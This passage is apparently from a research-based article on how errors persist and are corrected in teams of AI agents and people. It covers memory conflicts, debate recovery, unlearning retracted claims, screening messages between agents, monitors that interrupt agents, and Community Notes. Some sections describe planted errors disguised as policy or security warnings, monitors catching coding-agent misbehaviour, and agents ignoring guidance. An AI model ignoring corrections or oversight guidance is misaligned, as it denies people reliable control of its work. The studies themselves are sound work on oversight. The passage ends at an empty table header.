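Code contained about twice as much residue as writing. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged more corrections than they acted on, while in writing tasks they often made the change without mentioning it.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the work. A wrong assumption in a memo mostly affects sentences that a writer can change one at a time. In a program, it can determine the format of the data, the inputs that each function expects and the order of the steps. A model that patches the visible parts may leave all of this in place. At the wholesaler, the second agent might have chosen a forecasting method meant for very large volumes. Replacing 12,000 with 1,200 would update every figure but keep the unsuitable method.

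The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of structure from that of difficulty. The models failed most coding tasks, and residue is harder to score in code than in prose. Most traces were also slight. When the models could see the full conversation, only 1.2 percent of answers scored 2 or more. The models had also misread an ambiguous request, whereas the wholesaler's agents received a false number.

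The order of the messages also mattered, even though both versions contained the same information. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the request in 42.8 percent of tasks when the ambiguous part came first and in 50.0 percent when the clarification came first. For Flash, the figures were 45.7 and 55.4 percent. This could be because the models committed early to an interpretation, or because they generally give some positions in a conversation more weight than others.

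### Old and new versions in memory

An agent can also return to an error because the error is still in its memory. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using numbered statements, some of which contradicted earlier ones. They told the models that a higher number meant a newer statement, which replaced the older one. For each of 74 questions, a model received the current fact and three unrelated facts in one condition. In the other, an outdated version of the current fact replaced one of the unrelated facts.

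Without the outdated version, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. With it, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 33 correctly (44.6 percent), and the larger Qwen3-14B answered 65 (87.8 percent). In all 50 wrong answers, the model chose the outdated fact even though its input also contained the correction.

The models may have relied on the outdated facts because many were true in the real world and matched what the models had learned in training, rather than because they were older. For example, one older statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the newer one named Thomas Kyd. An agent has no such prior knowledge of a wholesaler's March orders, so it might accept the newer figure more readily. The difference between the two models also suggests that some agents would handle the conflict much better than others.

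Giving an agent more of its memory to read can make the problem worse. In a broader test with 100 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45 to 32 percent when the researchers increased the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens (pieces of words). The retrieved text always included the current fact. On questions where the fact also had an outdated version, the 64-token text already included both, so the additional text seems to have made an existing conflict harder to resolve.

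Keeping a single summary and rewriting it after every step would remove old versions, but the agent writes each summary partly from the previous one and can copy its mistakes. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated science laboratory. The agent's summary said that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The agent corrected the location in its summary but not the contents of the pot.

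Over the following steps, the agent kept the claim about the pot even though repeated observations showed that the pot was empty. The claim then became ambiguous and finally dropped out of the summary without the agent correcting it. The agent had corrected the location, but it later became wrong again while the agent was still in the kitchen. Choi and colleagues picked this episode after the fact from a single run of a small model, so it shows that corrected errors can return but not how often they do.

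Summaries can also remove the information an agent would need to recognise a mistake. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, 62.5 percent of summaries made an open question look settled. Models working from summaries met more requests than models working from the full conversation (48.7 against 43.2 percent), but their answers contained more residue (0.228 against 0.177). *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) notes that when a memory keeps a wrong conclusion but not its source, the agent can't work the conclusion out again and states the outdated value confidently. An empty memory would be safer, because the agent would be more likely to admit that it didn't know.

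### Errors that come back from outside

Cleaning one agent's memory achieves little if the next batch of documents contains the same error. AI models often use articles and reports written by other models as source material, so a false claim can return in a new form. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, studied this in a small simulated community. Two AI writers produced short articles about a disputed fact over five rounds, using twelve pieces of text each time. Six of these repeated a false version and two gave the correct one. From the third round, two more pieces were either the community's own latest articles or outside texts of the same length. The experiment covered twelve facts and four models.

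By the last round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when the writers read the community's own articles, compared with 85 of 96 when they read outside texts. The difference is 7.29 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.08 to 13.54. However, only 14 articles endorsed the claim when the writers read the community's own articles, compared with 22 when they read outside texts. This difference of 8.33 points is less certain, since its interval runs from a decrease of 22.92 points to an increase of 6.25.

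The articles about a NASA briefing show how a claim can spread while fewer writers endorse it. The briefing took place in Washington, but the false version placed it in Houston. After reading the community's own articles, no writer stated Houston as fact, but all eight final articles mentioned it as a possibility without rejecting it. An attribution such as "most community posts place the event in Houston" is more cautious than a plain assertion, but the next writer still reads the wrong city.

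Liu then edited some of the older articles to remove the false detail, for example by changing the phrase about Houston to "place it in one location". The edited articles still included the correct version and still gave the impression of a dispute. Across the twelve facts, 35 of 48 new articles repeated the false claim without rejecting it when the writers had read the original history, compared with 36 of 48 when they had read the edited one. In a second round, the count was 36 in both conditions.

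The edits probably made so little difference because the writers kept receiving the false version from outside. One model wrote that most posts placed the briefing in Houston even though Liu had removed the city from its history. Fewer than half of the older articles qualified for editing, which also weakened the test. The result suggests stopping the source of an error before cleaning up old documents, which may still help afterwards. If the wholesaler's agents kept reading the clerk's uncorrected file every morning, removing 12,000 from last week's summaries would achieve very little.

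The results also bear on how to word a correction. A note such as "some records show 12,000 orders for March, others 1,200" keeps the wrong figure available without rejecting it. A note that has to mention the old figure should state plainly that it is wrong.

### Groups that have already agreed

Members of a group may hold on to an error after another member points it out. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analyzed debates in which groups of AI agents, usually three to seven, answered a question separately, read each other's answers and revised their own. The questions covered subjects such as finance, medicine, ethics and programming. An AI model labelled the problems in 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

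In 94.9 percent of these failed debates, the model found a recovery failure, such as an ignored correction or a wrong interpretation that persisted after someone had challenged it. This figure is not very informative by itself, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover from an error. A more informative finding is that 91.2 percent of a sample of 500 debates that ended with the right answer also contained at least one error.

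| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Wrong interpretation kept after correction | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups made about as many reasoning errors as failed ones, but they recovered from them more often. This fits the view that a team needs to be good at correcting errors as well as avoiding them.

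However, the labelling model was given different instructions for the two groups. For failed debates, it had to identify what had gone wrong. For successful ones, it had to look for errors without being told the outcome. A model that has to explain a failure will probably report more recovery failures. Pitre and colleagues think the instructions explain why communication errors were more common in the successful debates (34.6 against 18.4 percent), and they interpret only large differences. The 57-percentage-point gap in recovery failures is large, but part of it may still come from the instructions.

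Even a perfectly measured gap would not prove that poor recovery caused the wrong answers, because a very hard question can make agents both answer wrongly and fail to recognise a good correction. The order of events doesn't establish causality either, according to Pitre and colleagues. Agents ignored corrections 1.6 times as often after a premature agreement as in comparable debates without one, but premature agreement was also 1.2 times as common after an ignored correction.

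The majority's first answer strongly predicted the group's final answer. Across the six question-answering data sets, groups reached the right answer in about a third of cases when the majority started out wrong, and ended up wrong in about 9 percent of cases when it started out right. Discussion did more good than harm overall, but most groups with a wrong majority still ended up wrong. Medical questions were an exception, with about 60 percent of these groups recovering, compared with only 11 percent on ethics questions.

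Pitre and colleagues have better evidence of cause for some features of the debates, because they ran the same questions with only one feature changed. Letting agents look up evidence reduced wrong answers on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Evidence may help agents answer correctly from the start, so the result doesn't show how much it helps them recover from errors. But it suggests that when a correction is disputed, a team should check a source before asking more agents for an opinion.

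### People and retracted information

People also keep reasoning from information after learning that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They read early on that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Most participants remembered the correction, but many still referred to the paint and gas when they explained how the fire had behaved. They did so less if the correction also offered another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

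Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined experiments of this kind in a 2020 meta-analysis. On average, corrections removed most, but not all, of the false information's influence. They worked less well if people had encountered the false information several times or if the correction was delayed.

The warehouse study suggests that withdrawing a claim before a replacement is ready leaves a gap in the explanation, which people may fill with the information they already have. If the wholesaler's manager learns only that the March total is unreliable, 12,000 may remain the only number the manager can think of. The right figure should therefore follow soon after the retraction.

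Scientists also keep using withdrawn work. *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider, 2021) examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only about 5 percent of the passages mentioned the retraction. Some authors may have cited the paper to criticise it or to use a part that was still sound, but probably most didn't know about the retraction. In those cases the correction hadn't reached them, which is a different problem from when a reader knows about a correction and relies on the error anyway.

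An AI model can repeat a retracted finding without citing any paper, because it learned the finding in training. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested whether further training can remove such claims from a model. They took 141 claims from 91 retracted papers and wrote two sets of questions about them. Before the further training, the model OLMo gave the retracted paper's answer to 88 percent of the questions in the first set and 85 percent in the second. The researchers had chosen questions that OLMo could answer, so these rates don't show how often models repeat retracted claims in general.

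They then trained OLMo to forget the answers to the first set. The rate fell to 45 percent on those questions but only to 78 percent on the second set, even though both covered the same claims. OLMo had mostly learned not to give certain answers. With a different method, Llama forgot much more of both sets, but its score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 65 to 51 percent. Until such methods improve, an organisation would do better to have its agents check each paper they use against a current list of retractions.

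### Starting again from the corrected version

One remedy for the residue that patching leaves is to throw out the affected work and rebuild it. Lin and colleagues tried this by telling the models, after the clarification, to discard their earlier assumptions and start again from the corrected request. Average residue fell from 0.100 to 0, and the share of requests met rose from 17.5 to 27.5 percent. Even without residue, the models still failed most of the tasks. The test was small, and the researchers warn against treating such an instruction as a general solution.

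Another small test compared what models did before they had all the information. Average residue was 1.20 when models answered at once, 0.82 when they listed their assumptions first, and 0.40 when they asked the user a question first. Residue disappeared only when the models settled the open question and then produced the whole answer from the settled version.

Keeping a list of assumptions is not enough if the wrong ones stay on it. Models that kept a single record of the current state of the task had more residue than models with just the conversation (0.295 against 0.177), and models that kept track of several possible interpretations had far more (1.029). Entries that no longer apply need to be clearly marked. Poikarayil and colleagues recommend something similar for agent memory, which would let a system keep an outdated fact for its records without offering it to the agent as current.

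However, rebuilding everything takes a lot of effort and discards sound work. This hardly matters for a one-page summary, but in a project with hundreds of files, the team first needs to know which parts relied on the error.

### Recording what depends on what

According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), many memory systems for AI agents overwrite or invalidate single facts without reconsidering the facts that depend on them. If a project's deadline moves, an agent may record the new date but keep the staff assignments and meetings planned around the old one. Truth-maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, address this problem by storing the reasons for each belief, so that the system can reconsider the belief when one of its reasons fails.

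A system with recorded dependencies can follow the links from a wrong fact to everything built on it. But not everything it reaches this way is wrong. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) expresses this as

$$\text{Affected}(I) \subseteq R(I),$$

where $I$ is the set of facts known to be invalid, $R(I)$ is everything connected to them through a chain of dependencies, and $\text{Affected}(I)$ is the part that really needs revision. Suppose the wholesaler's forecast recommends hiring another driver because of the March orders and because customers have complained about late deliveries. The recommendation is in $R(I)$, but it may still be right because of the complaints.

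*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) therefore has its system check for independent support before discarding anything. The system looks for another path back to a source that the error did not affect, such as a user message or tool output. The check considers only how the sources are linked, so a weak second source could lead the system to keep a conclusion it should discard. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) likewise treats a link to a changed fact as a reason to review a decision, but not as proof that the decision is wrong.

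Someone also has to record the dependencies, and records are rarely complete. Software can log which files an agent opened, but such a log only approximates the true dependencies (*MemShift*, 2026), since an agent may open a file without using it. Where a dependency wasn't recorded, a model can propose one. In *TRACE* (2026), one step suggests pairs of statements in which the newer might invalidate the older, and a second step checks each pair against the original observations. For example, a confirmed change of destination may invalidate a trip's itinerary, but a later conversation about train travel does not. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, so the system can miss some dependencies.

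Finding the affected work doesn't ensure a good repair either. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026), agents recorded failed checks so that later revisions could return to them. A GLM model made the same repairs with fewer calls, but a DeepSeek model sometimes spread an error from an earlier step when it returned to a failed check. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each lesson in an agent's memory to the run it came from. The link lets the agent recheck the lesson but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

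In a mixed team, a dependency record can also serve as a list of people to notify. In the formula at the start of this section, using it this way would raise $r$, while rebuilding would raise $v$. The record works best for agents, which leave logs. A manager who glances at a forecast and then phones a supplier leaves no log linking the two, so the team may still have to ask its human members what they did with a figure.

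### Blocking errors between agents

The message screening by Xie and colleagues, which slowed the spread of errors in teams made up only of AI agents, also uses dependency records. Their software sits between the agents, splits each message into single claims, and compares these with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the software blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. The software either lets uncertain claims through with a warning label or checks them further against a knowledge base.

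The software has three settings. The fast setting labels uncertain claims without checking them further, the balanced one checks those that come from influential agents, and the strict one checks them all. The table compares the three settings with teams in which each agent only reviewed its own message before sending it. The last two columns are averages for runs that produced a usable result without the error.

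| Method | Error absent from final result | Usable result without the error | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The fast setting kept the error out of the final result in 89 percent of runs, but used 1.7 times as many tokens as self-review and took 1.6 times as long. The strict setting used 4.5 times as many tokens and took 2.4 times as long, but kept the error out in only another 5 percent of runs. An extra minute or two is trivial for a team that writes a weekly forecast, but the extra time and tokens could be substantial for a team whose agents exchange thousands of messages a day.

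These are averages over three software frameworks and three ways of presenting the error, and some combinations did worse. In the LangGraph framework, the fast setting kept the error out in only 58.3 percent of runs when the false claim looked like company policy. When it looked like an urgent security warning, all three settings kept it out in 76.7 percent of runs.

A safeguard can also keep an error out of the final result by stopping the work before there is a result. A competing safeguard that checked whole messages kept the error out in 79 percent of runs, but only 11 percent of runs ended with a usable result. The new software works on single claims, so it can return one faulty sentence and let the rest of the work continue.

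Xie and colleagues planted all the errors and, in two of the three conditions, disguised them to look trustworthy. Ordinary slips might be easier to stop because nobody has disguised them, or harder because the knowledge base contains nothing about them. The software mostly acts before a claim reaches the next agent, so the tests are better evidence about preventing agents from adopting an error than about repairing a project that has relied on one for days.

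The researchers also tested the software with parts removed. When it could detect false claims but not block them or send them back, it kept the error out of only 3.1 percent of runs, compared with 2.2 percent with no protection. This version still used nearly five times as many tokens as an unprotected team.

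## When to correct at once and when to wait

Correcting every suspected error immediately has drawbacks. Blocking a doubtful claim protects a team if the claim is wrong, but takes away useful information if it is right. Even if the claim is wrong, the agent that made it might have fixed it a moment later. Researchers have measured some of these drawbacks, mostly in experiments with only AI agents.

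### Errors that agents resolve themselves

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces, or step-by-step records of agents at work. In one trace, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later. Agents often recovered on their own like this, especially on desktop tasks.

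| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Resolved by the agent itself | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median steps to recovery | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery, in steps | 78 | 48 |

The two columns are hard to compare because the web tasks used a different model and their records contained no screenshots that could confirm a recovery. Models differ a good deal in the share of their errors they resolve. On desktop tasks, the share was 45.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both of which are now old.

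The medians suggest a time limit for waiting. They cover only the errors that agents resolved, so at least half of 54.8 percent, or 27.4 percent of all desktop errors, were gone within two steps. For an error that is still there after two steps, the chance of a later self-recovery is then at most

$$\frac{0.274}{1-0.274} \approx 0.38.$$

For web tasks, the same calculation gives at most 20 percent after three steps. Waiting briefly is reasonable, but it becomes less so with each step that passes without a recovery.

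A monitor could also try to predict which errors will last. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that uses the agent's last five steps. Depending on the model, it identified 59 to 75 percent of the errors that the agent did not resolve, and 70 to 72 percent of its warnings were correct.

Agents completed the task more often when they resolved all their errors than when they resolved only some or none. In the 727 traces with errors, they completed the task 60.0 percent of the time when they resolved every error, 18.0 percent when they resolved some, and 20.6 percent when they resolved none. The rate for resolving some may be so low because those traces must contain at least two errors, so they probably include more of the hard tasks.

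Duan and colleagues did not test any interventions, so their study cannot show that waiting is better than helping. With a hint, an agent that recovered in two steps might have finished sooner, and some of the failed tasks might have succeeded. Some evidence suggests that agents learn from their own repairs. After recovering from one error, they resolved 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5 percent of later errors of other types. However, some types of error may just be easier to fix, which could also explain the difference.

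These agents also worked alone, so no colleague could adopt an agent's error before the agent resolved it. If the wholesaler's first agent had been about to recheck its summary before sending it, waiting would have done no harm. Once the second agent had read the summary, it would no longer have been enough for the first agent to correct its own mistake.

### The break-even point

Whether to withdraw a suspect message depends on how likely it is to be wrong and on what the team loses if it is right. Suppose that withdrawing a wrong message improves the result by $G$ on average, and withdrawing a right one worsens it by $L$. If the message is wrong with probability $p$, the expected benefit of withdrawing it is

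$$pG-(1-p)L,$$

which is positive if

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Gong and colleagues provide figures for both quantities. In their study, an agent with its own evidence either saw another agent's message or did not. The table gives gains and losses in percentage points of accuracy. The losses follow from the average effect of removing every message and the share of messages that were wrong.

| Test set | Gain if wrong | Loss if right | Break-even |
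|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 10.9 | 20.7 | 66% |
| LBMusique | 6.7 | 18.9 | 74% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 1.7 | 25.4 | 94% |

On the BIRD database questions, removing a message is worthwhile only if it is at least 66 percent likely to be wrong. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the threshold is 94 percent, because the receiver depended heavily on the message and improved little when a wrong one was removed. The estimate of that small improvement is uncertain because it is based on only 16 wrong messages.

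Gong and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flag messages that were probably wrong, and removed only those. On BIRD, 91.8 percent of the flagged messages were wrong, and accuracy rose from 40.0 to 46.0 percent. On LBMusique, 81.1 percent were wrong, and accuracy rose from 53.9 to 55.3 percent. On 2WikiMultihopQA, only 35.0 percent were wrong, and accuracy fell from 74.2 to 73.0 percent. The rule correctly predicts the direction of all three changes, but with 120 to 160 questions per set, changes this small could be due to chance.

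The threshold also depends on who takes over once the message is removed. When a model from a different family answered the flagged questions without the message, accuracy rose on all three sets, even on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it reached 76.9 percent. A team with a good substitute can therefore act on weaker suspicions. The wholesaler's second agent had no substitute for the summary and could not have produced a forecast without it.

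### Interrupting work in progress

Correcting an agent in the middle of a task adds a further risk, because the interruption itself can throw it off course. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this with a small AI critic that predicted failure. When the critic raised an alarm, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Their rule for whole tasks has the same form as the one for messages. If an agent fails a share $p$ of its tasks, and interventions rescue a share $r$ of the failures but spoil a share $d$ of the successes, intervening pays if

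$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In a pilot with simulated household tasks, interventions turned about 12 percent of failures into successes and about 56 percent of successes into failures. At those rates, intervening should help only if the agent fails more than 82 percent of the time. The agent failed 89 percent of the time, and in the full test the added warning raised its success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 percent. On questions that agents usually answered correctly, none of the interventions improved the average success rate, and the rate for one model, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64 to about 38 percent.

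Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic would rate the failing one as riskier about 94 percent of the time. The harm came from how agents reacted to being interrupted. On the question-answering tasks, all the observed harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer or was about to give it. A simple rule of never intervening before the sixth step did about as well as the critic, though still worse than leaving the agent alone.

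AI monitors seem inclined to step in too early. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), AI "teachers" watched a weaker model solve problems and could interrupt once. They interrupted on 90 percent of problems, after seeing an average of 18 percent of the reasoning. Of these interruptions, 25.5 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4 percent did the reverse. Teachers who first saw the whole solution and its result interrupted on 54 percent of problems, and 1.2 percent of their interruptions turned a right answer into a wrong one. Knowing the result probably explains much of this improvement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of waiting. In a smaller test with brain teasers, human teachers waited longer than the models.

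Giving an agent correct, up-to-date information can make it less likely to succeed. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent through simulated household tasks, sometimes showing it an outdated view of its surroundings. They then continued each run twice from the same point, once with a fresh look and once without. Among tasks the agent could normally complete, an immediate fresh look lowered success by 6.5 percentage points when nothing was wrong. It raised success by 7.5 points when the view was outdated, but the confidence interval runs from −3.2 to 18.3.

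Xiao and colleagues also tested delaying the fresh look. Its effects on outdated and correct views differed by 14.0 points without delay and by 18.3, 15.1 and 14.0 points after delays of one, two and four actions, so there was no steady trend. Choosing which runs should get a fresh look was more promising than choosing a fixed moment for it. A program that estimated whether a fresh look would help triggered it in 16 percent of runs. This raised overall success from 70.3 to 73.3 percent without interrupting any run in which the view was correct.

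### Time to find the exact fault

Waiting can also improve a correction by giving someone time to find out what is wrong. Gong and colleagues compared a general note that the message might contain errors with a warning that named the wrong answer and the evidence against it. The precise warning helped most, the general note helped less, and a precise warning about the wrong place did not help. The researchers already knew where the errors were, but a real team has to find them and could point to the wrong place if it hurries.

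But a more detailed warning does not always help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation tailored to the situation, one model's success rate rose from 49.7 to 54.0 percent, still below the 57.0 percent it achieved without interventions. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell further, from 36.7 to 24.7 percent. The agent's own model wrote these explanations after alarms that could be false, so some may have described faults that did not exist.

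*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a field test at Meta of a system that monitors coding agents as people work with them and sends the agents guidance on what they are doing wrong. After a single piece of guidance, 91 percent of the agents recovered, but many would have recovered anyway. In a separate comparison, the system found misbehaviour in 15.1 percent of its checks when it gave guidance and in 18.6 percent when it only monitored, a much smaller effect than the recovery rate suggests.

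In a 15-day randomised test, engineers had to step in 4.2 percent less often per session when the system was on. The comparison group received no guidance, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from naming the fault. Nanda and colleagues noticed that guidance sometimes arrived after the agent had recovered, when it was redundant but not necessarily harmful.

### When people remember a correction

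The best time to correct people also depends on what they will remember later. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 participants 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after they had read and rated it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

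| Tag shown | Change in misjudged headlines after a week |
|---|---|
| Before | +6.6% and −5.7% (two experiments) |
| During | −8.6% |
| After | −25.3% |

Brashier and colleagues suggest that a tag is easier to remember when it follows a person's own judgement, because it then works like feedback. For false headlines alone, the effects of tags shown during and after reading did not differ significantly. The advantage of waiting came mainly from better recognition of true headlines.

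The experiment suggests that someone reviewing a report may remember a correction better if they first judge the figure themselves. But "after" meant immediately after each headline, so the experiment doesn't support leaving a colleague with a wrong figure for days. Nobody in the experiment had acted on a headline or built further work on it, as the wholesaler's manager had done with the forecast.

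Even a well-timed correction loses some of its effect over time. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020), average belief in a corrected claim was 1.92 in an immediate test and 3.82 in a later one. Among people who had seen the claim without a correction, the averages were 3.88 and 5.06. The correction still reduced belief in the later test, but by less. A manager who hears on Thursday that the March total was wrong may need a reminder when planning next month's purchases.

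### Telling first and repairing later

A team can avoid much of the conflict between speed and care by acknowledging an error first and fixing it later. The colleague in accounts could have written, "The March total of 12,000 looks wrong. Please don't order from it until I've checked the order records, which I'll do by noon." Like a retraction, this notice can go out before anyone has the right figure.

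Such notices take up people's attention, particularly when errors are rare. Suppose a checker reads 1,000 figures a week, of which 20 are wrong. It catches 18 of the errors but also flags 5 percent of the correct figures, which adds 49 false alarms. Only 18 of its 67 notices, or 27 percent, are right. Withdrawing every flagged figure would do more harm than good at any of the break-even points in Gong's experiment. Spending a minute on each notice to catch 18 errors could still be worthwhile, as long as people keep reading the notices.

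People tend to respond less to alarms that are usually false, so they may ignore correction notices if most are mistaken. Notices can also make unflagged work look more reliable than it is. Brashier and colleagues point to earlier research in which warnings on some headlines made people more willing to believe headlines without warnings. A team should therefore avoid presenting unflagged figures as verified.

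Agents may not heed a notice either. In 37 percent of the failed recoveries that Nanda and colleagues classified by hand, an agent ignored the guidance. General warnings did little to help Gong's receivers, so having the software refuse a purchase until someone confirms a doubtful figure is more reliable than telling the purchasing agent that the figure is in doubt.

That kind of hold is most valuable before an action that the team cannot undo. The break-even rule still applies, with $L$ as the cost of an unnecessary hold and $G$ as the loss that a justified one prevents. If holding the stock order for a few hours costs 50 euros and unwanted stock would cost 20,000, the threshold is

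$$\frac{50}{50+20{,}000} \approx 0.25\%.$$

With these invented but plausible amounts, a suspicion that is right 27 percent of the time is far too weak to justify deleting the figure, but more than enough to justify holding the order. The threshold for holding the order rises when delay is expensive, for example if customers are waiting for the goods. When the results of doing nothing can't be reversed, as with two aircraft on converging paths, the controller has to act at once.

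## What happened where corrections came quickly or late

The break-even rules for acting or waiting are based on laboratory tests and invented costs. To measure the effects of delay in ordinary use, researchers need a setting where people and machines correct shared work every day and the speed of correction changes for some outside reason. Wikipedia and the social network X come closest. On both, people make most of the errors, and software helps other people correct them. Evidence about errors that AI agents make in ordinary use comes mainly from publicised incidents, which are much harder to compare.

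### When Wikipedia's bot stopped working

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so some edits are vandalism, such as insults or deleted paragraphs. ClueBot NG, a program on the English-language edition, uses machine learning to recognise vandalism and reverts it (restores the earlier text) without asking a person. People revert much of the rest, some of them using software that picks out suspicious edits. ClueBot NG has no language model, so it isn't an AI agent as defined here. Vandalism is deliberate, so it is strictly a violation rather than an error, but somebody still has to notice and repair it.

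In the first half of 2011 the bot went down four times, for days to weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as a natural experiment, comparing how long bad edits lasted with and without the bot. The comparison is valid if the outages were unrelated to the amount of vandalism and to how busy the human editors were. Because there were four separate outages, a coincidence such as a school holiday is less likely to explain the result.

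The overall time to revert an edit almost doubled while the bot was down. At first, people and other programs reverted a significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but they eventually caught up. The bot therefore affected how soon edits were reverted much more than whether they were reverted. Someone who checked the same articles long afterwards might have found no sign of the outages, so a study of only the finished work can miss the whole benefit of fast correction.

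Faster correction meant that fewer readers saw the vandalism. If traffic is steady, doubling the time that vandalism stays up doubles the number of readers who see it. But that number may not have doubled during the outages, because human editors may have watched the popular pages first. In that case, the delay grew mostly on pages that few people read.

The outages did limited damage because people who knew the work could take it over. An office that has left all its checking to an agent for two years may not have such people. The study also predates ORES, a service that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, introduced in 2015. ORES scores new edits by how likely they are to be damaging, which gave editors another way to find the worst ones if a bot failed. Editors now also have to deal with pages generated by language models. In August 2025, editors of the English edition agreed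 on a rule for quickly deleting pages that someone had evidently generated this way and posted without review. A fluent page with invented references is harder to spot than an insult, and the 2011 figures are a poor guide to how long such a page would last.

### What a note does to a false post

On X, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, called Community Notes. Any volunteer can propose a note, but X shows it to all users only if contributors who normally disagree with each other rate it helpful. This takes a minimum of about ten ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the feature at SpaceXAI.

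A note leaves the post in place, so its effect depends on whether people stop sharing what they now know to be misleading. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues measured this in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), using about 40,000 posts on which somebody had proposed a note. For posts that received a visible note, they used a method called synthetic control to estimate how many reposts there would have been without it. The estimate came from a weighted mix of similar posts whose combined history matched the real post's until the note appeared. Once a note was visible, posts got 46.1 percent fewer reposts than estimated. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only 11.6 percent.

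The gap between the two figures gives a rough idea of how late the notes came. Let $e$ be the reduction in reposts after the note, and $f$ the share of all reposts that would have come after that point. The reduction over the whole life of the post is then $fe$, so

$$f = \frac{0.116}{0.461} \approx 0.25.$$

About three quarters of the sharing had happened before anyone saw the note. This estimate is crude because it divides one average by another, but it helps in deciding what to improve. A note convincing enough to stop all further reposts would have reduced the total by only 25 percent, while an ordinary note that appeared halfway through the sharing would have reduced it by 23 percent.

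In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) used a different comparison, called difference-in-differences. They compared the change in reposting when a note appeared with the change over the same period among posts without a visible note. They found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and roughly doubled the odds that their authors deleted them. Their result could differ from Slaughter's because of differences in the posts or the methods.

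Both designs can overstate a note's effect. If a newspaper debunks a rumour, people may stop sharing it in the same hour that contributors rate the note helpful, and the drop is then wrongly attributed to the note. Chuai and colleagues also warn that notes may arrive too late for the early, most viral stage. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, compared engagement with misleading posts before and after the feature was introduced and found no significant drop. The results are compatible, since notes can work well on the posts that receive them in time while most of the false material spreads without them.

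### Whether AI note writers shortened the delay

On 2 September 2025, X began letting AI programs propose notes. People still decide which notes appear by rating them, so the system is a mixed team with thousands of members. The most productive program is X's own Community Writer, which searches the web, drafts notes and filters out those that contributors would probably reject. Miller and colleagues evaluated it over four weeks in June 2026, when it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those rated helpful.

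To measure speed, they took posts on which both the Community Writer and someone else had proposed a note, and checked whose surviving note came first. The Community Writer's came first on 60 percent of them. Miller and colleagues report that an AI writer built by Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker was slower than human writers, although its notes did better than the human average after the researchers adjusted for how many people saw and rated them.

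The way X hands out work may explain the difference. X gives AI writers feeds of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot whether the post is true, rather than letting them respond to every post on the site. The smallest feed contains posts that several people have flagged, and the largest also includes posts with weaker signals. New AI writers start with the smallest feed and earn access to the others with a record of helpful notes.

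| Feed | Posts per day | Median age of a post in the feed | Age of the newest tenth | Coverage of posts with a helpful human note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
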